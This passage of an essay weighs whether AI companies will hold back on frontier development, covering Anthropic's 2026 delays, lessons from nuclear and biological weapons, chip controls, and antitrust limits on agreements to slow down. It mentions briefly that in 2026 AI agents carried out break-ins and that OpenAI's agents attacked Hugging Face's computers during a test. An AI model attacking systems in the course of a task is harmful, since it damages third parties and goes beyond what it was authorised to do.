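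The prospectus is better evidence than either guess, because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. It disclosed the delay as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something.

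But the prospectus gives protection against theft of the weights as the reason. Keeping criminals and hostile governments from stealing a dangerous model would make the public safer and would also protect Anthropic's most valuable asset. The improvements in alignment are harder to explain as asset protection, though customers presumably like reliable models.

Some critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". Economists call this *regulatory capture*, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. The proposed law would spare most start-ups because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But a company trying to reach the frontier would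 face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, according to UA.News, that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas AI companies are arguing in public before voters who already distrust them. But Anthropic was also lobbying in private, which weakens his point. In October journalists obtained a draft bill that it had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, a provision Anthropic promised to revise after the leak. Amodei opposed overriding most state rules in his November essay, but the draft is probably a better guide to what the company expected Congress to accept.

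### How the companies do on the four tests

Leaders at all the main American companies had said something about the danger before these decisions. Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed public warnings in 2023. Zuckerberg had said less, but he cited safety when he delayed Muse.

The companies differed widely in what they gave up. Anthropic gave up months of general sales of Mythos and at least six weeks of pretraining. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and weeks of training. Meta postponed one model for an unknown length of time. Google and SpaceXAI supported pacing but gave up nothing that outsiders can identify.

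The Mythos restriction is the strongest evidence that awareness of danger restrained a company, because Anthropic held back a model that customers wanted before any public disaster. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes next, since it followed a bad test result rather than an accident. The August pauses and OpenAI's September pause are weaker evidence of foresight, because both companies were reacting to damage their systems had already done. Amodei says the November delay was different, and no one has produced an incident that contradicts him, but the summer's break-ins had probably changed his staff's idea of adequate security. Too little is known about Meta's decision to judge its motive.

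On the fourth test, Mythos is again the strongest case. OpenAI's August pause seems to have changed little, since Astra followed so soon. OpenAI's later steps may have slowed it more, but Google released its four Gemini models that same autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the comparison should go back further. In his view, Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also makes its rivals hurry, and its precautions are still far from adequate.

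Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He reasons that if AI would go well about 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic led and only 60 per cent if someone else did, stopping would be a bad bet. His argument depends entirely on the 20-point difference, which is Tan's saviour premium.

The November delay might still slow progress at the frontier if OpenAI is also behind schedule and Google doesn't take the lead. Its effect will become clearer when Anthropic releases its next model and people can compare it with what rivals have released by then. Measuring the delay itself would require Anthropic's original schedule, which nobody outside the company is known to have seen.

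## Whether the past cases apply to AI

The AI companies' delays in 2026 were short and recent, so anyone predicting what worried developers will do next has to rely mostly on older technologies. Researchers have found reasons for both hope and pessimism in that record. How well it applies to AI depends largely on how closely AI resembles the technologies that people gave up.

### Lessons from restraint

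In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas argues that people who consider AI unstoppable rely on a history that leaves out most counterexamples. One of his examples is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which in the early 1990s ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Fear doesn't seem to have caused that decision, but Maas thinks such cases still matter because they show there are many ways to stop a technology. Governments could, for example, steer investment in computer hardware towards some kinds of AI and away from others.

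Maas doesn't expect AI to be easy to restrain. He says countries and organisations that held back on their own often did so when a technology would take a long time to build and earn nothing before it was finished. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work, or if the public disliked the technology. Project Pluto, the nuclear-powered missile, had no use until it was finished and had only one customer, so the Pentagon could end it with one decision. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI. His judgement about public aversion may be out of date, because he wrote it three months before ChatGPT appeared.

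AI Impacts drew its lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. It concluded that social norms can outweigh very large benefits, especially when regulations support them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might have lost its standing among doctors and gone out of business.

Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is young, because outsiders defer to them and a few prestigious people can set its norms. But a taboo among scientists can end quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. It may be too late for a taboo on AI to work, because many people have already built careers on it.

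Regulators can hold back valuable technologies partly because they don't share in the gains. People blame them for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit for successes. An AI company that tests its own models has nearly the opposite incentive. AI Impacts suggests considering something like the ethics boards that review medical trials, but the reviewers would need to recognise what they were regulating. A nuclear power station is easy to recognise under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

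The history of the lie detector suggests that restraint depends heavily on whether someone has the power to refuse a technology. American courts began rejecting lie detector results as evidence in the 1920s, and scientists later helped keep them out of courtrooms. But employers didn't need a judge's permission to use the test. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 1983 government estimate that more than a million tests a year were given for hiring outside the federal government.

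### What researchers have learned from nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries will reject an agreement that locks in a rival's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

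The works disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's secrecy campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas. He argued that an AI developer therefore shouldn't put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. This is a strong objection to any plan to race ahead and then use the lead to be careful.

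Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Critics say that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions can. They also point out that no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

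Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where the two cases differ, because it provides useful concepts, warnings about what won't work, and precedents for ambitious proposals. Those are good reasons to study nuclear history, but a poor basis for predicting whether AI developers will hold back, since such a prediction depends on how similar the cases are.

### Why AI may be harder to restrain

The US government owned the Manhattan Project and could have ended it. Private companies lead AI development, and if one of them stops, the others can hire its staff and take its customers.

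AI developers can also sell what they have built at every stage, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb was worthless. Each new model brings in money that can help pay for the next, so a pause costs a company revenue immediately, long before anyone knows whether the technology would have become dangerous. But early sales also help the case for restraint, because people see small accidents before large ones. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite accidents and scandals from years or decades ago. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have a similar effect.

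Software is also easy to copy. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't get every copy back. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the world's default source of models that anyone can download and modify. A later ban could stop new models but would do little about copies already downloaded.

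People could build most earlier weapons and still decide not to use them, as armies did with gas in the Second World War. An AI system may cause harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Restraint therefore has to begin during development. It may also have to be nearly perfect. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, whereas two nuclear power stations are only about twice as risky as one.

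As with mirror-image bacteria, though, the danger threatens the developers too, which gives those who believe the warning a reason to stop.

### What makes restraint easier

Only a few companies can build frontier models, so an agreement would need few signatures. These companies also depend on specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could use this, building on a proposal by Scher and colleagues to track chips and ban the largest training runs. Under the plan, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, while people could keep using existing models.

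Chip controls become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If governments capped training at one-hundredth of the computation a dangerous model now requires, and the trend continued, developers could train that model within the cap after a little over four years (3⁴ is 81). Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. This research would be harder to police than chips because some of it needs little equipment.

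AI companies also have more power to stop than earlier developers did. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists felt powerless because they had no authority to limit what they were building. The head of an AI company can postpone a training run, as Amodei did in November 2026. His employees' position is closer to that of the Chicago physicists. In a July 2026 statement, senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

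### An awkward case for each side

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a difficult case for optimists, who argue that people have often given up technologies that others thought inevitable and that a worried AI industry could do the same with help from norms, regulators and control of chips. By Maas's criteria, germ weapons should have been unusually easy to give up, because nobody could sell them, the state controlled the work and most people found them repugnant. The Soviet government expanded its programme anyway, even though a treaty banned such weapons. Public aversion had no effect because the public didn't know about the programme.

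The United States gave up its germ weapons, so the features Maas lists may make restraint more likely without guaranteeing it. This is some reason for optimism, but less so if one government or company could cause a global disaster alone.

Pessimists think competition will override developers' good intentions. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, as they did at Asilomar, but that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology claims that researchers' voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever" been sufficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that voluntary limits on AI will fail because the incentives to break them are too strong.

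Gene splicing is an awkward case because companies competing to make valuable drugs apparently followed federal guidelines they weren't required to follow. Boeing is an odd example of self-regulation because aircraft makers already had a government regulator.

A pessimist can reply that the biotechnology companies gave up little, since the guidelines let most work go ahead and compliance protected them from lawsuits, and that a government agency had written the rules. The pessimistic claim is more convincing if it is narrowed to say that companies rarely hold back alone when doing so loses them customers. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos is at least a partial exception even to this narrower claim.

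### Binding rivals by law

Rivalry between companies differs from rivalry between countries because companies in the same country share a government. No authority could force both Truman and Stalin to stop, but Congress could impose the same limit on every American AI company at once. A company that obeyed would have no reason to fear losing to a domestic rival that was free to continue.

Congress was considering several such proposals in late 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the government. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's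 Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

Without a law requiring it, companies could agree to slow down, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a promise to slow AI as a limit on output. It would probably be more lenient toward companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own schedules.

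Competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even for the sake of safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would endanger public safety. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, points to a European case in which carmakers were fined for agreeing not to do better than emissions rules required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies say they want to protect the public more, but they too would be agreeing to hold back an improvement that customers might want.

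Four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Much of their evidence is public statements, but executives can praise the same essay without having made a deal. The case was still pending on 27 October, when the users opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the lawsuit (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

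AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to get one, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

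Antitrust officials were sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a specific concern and alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That policy could help companies warn one another about dangerous AI behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI.

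Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One preferred regulating AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that their own incentives wouldn't keep the public safe. The Manhattan Institute suggested giving companies legal protection for cooperating on security if they regularly released models for anyone to download. The models would have to pass safety tests first, but one that passed by mistake could not be recalled.

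Current law therefore leaves companies free to slow down individually, which would probably achieve much less than a common limit, judging by the race models. The safest way to get a common limit is for the government to impose it. A company that sincerely wants one has good reason to ask for regulation, but so does a company that wants to keep out competitors, so the rules a company proposes are better evidence of its motive than the fact that it asked.

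American law also can't bind a company in China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a government that restrains only its own industry leaves itself exposed to foreign progress, and that an agreement between two countries lasts only while each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. It examines the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's plan to begin with the democracies a club whose "membership rules" were written before anyone had announced the guest list (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Soviet officials made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.
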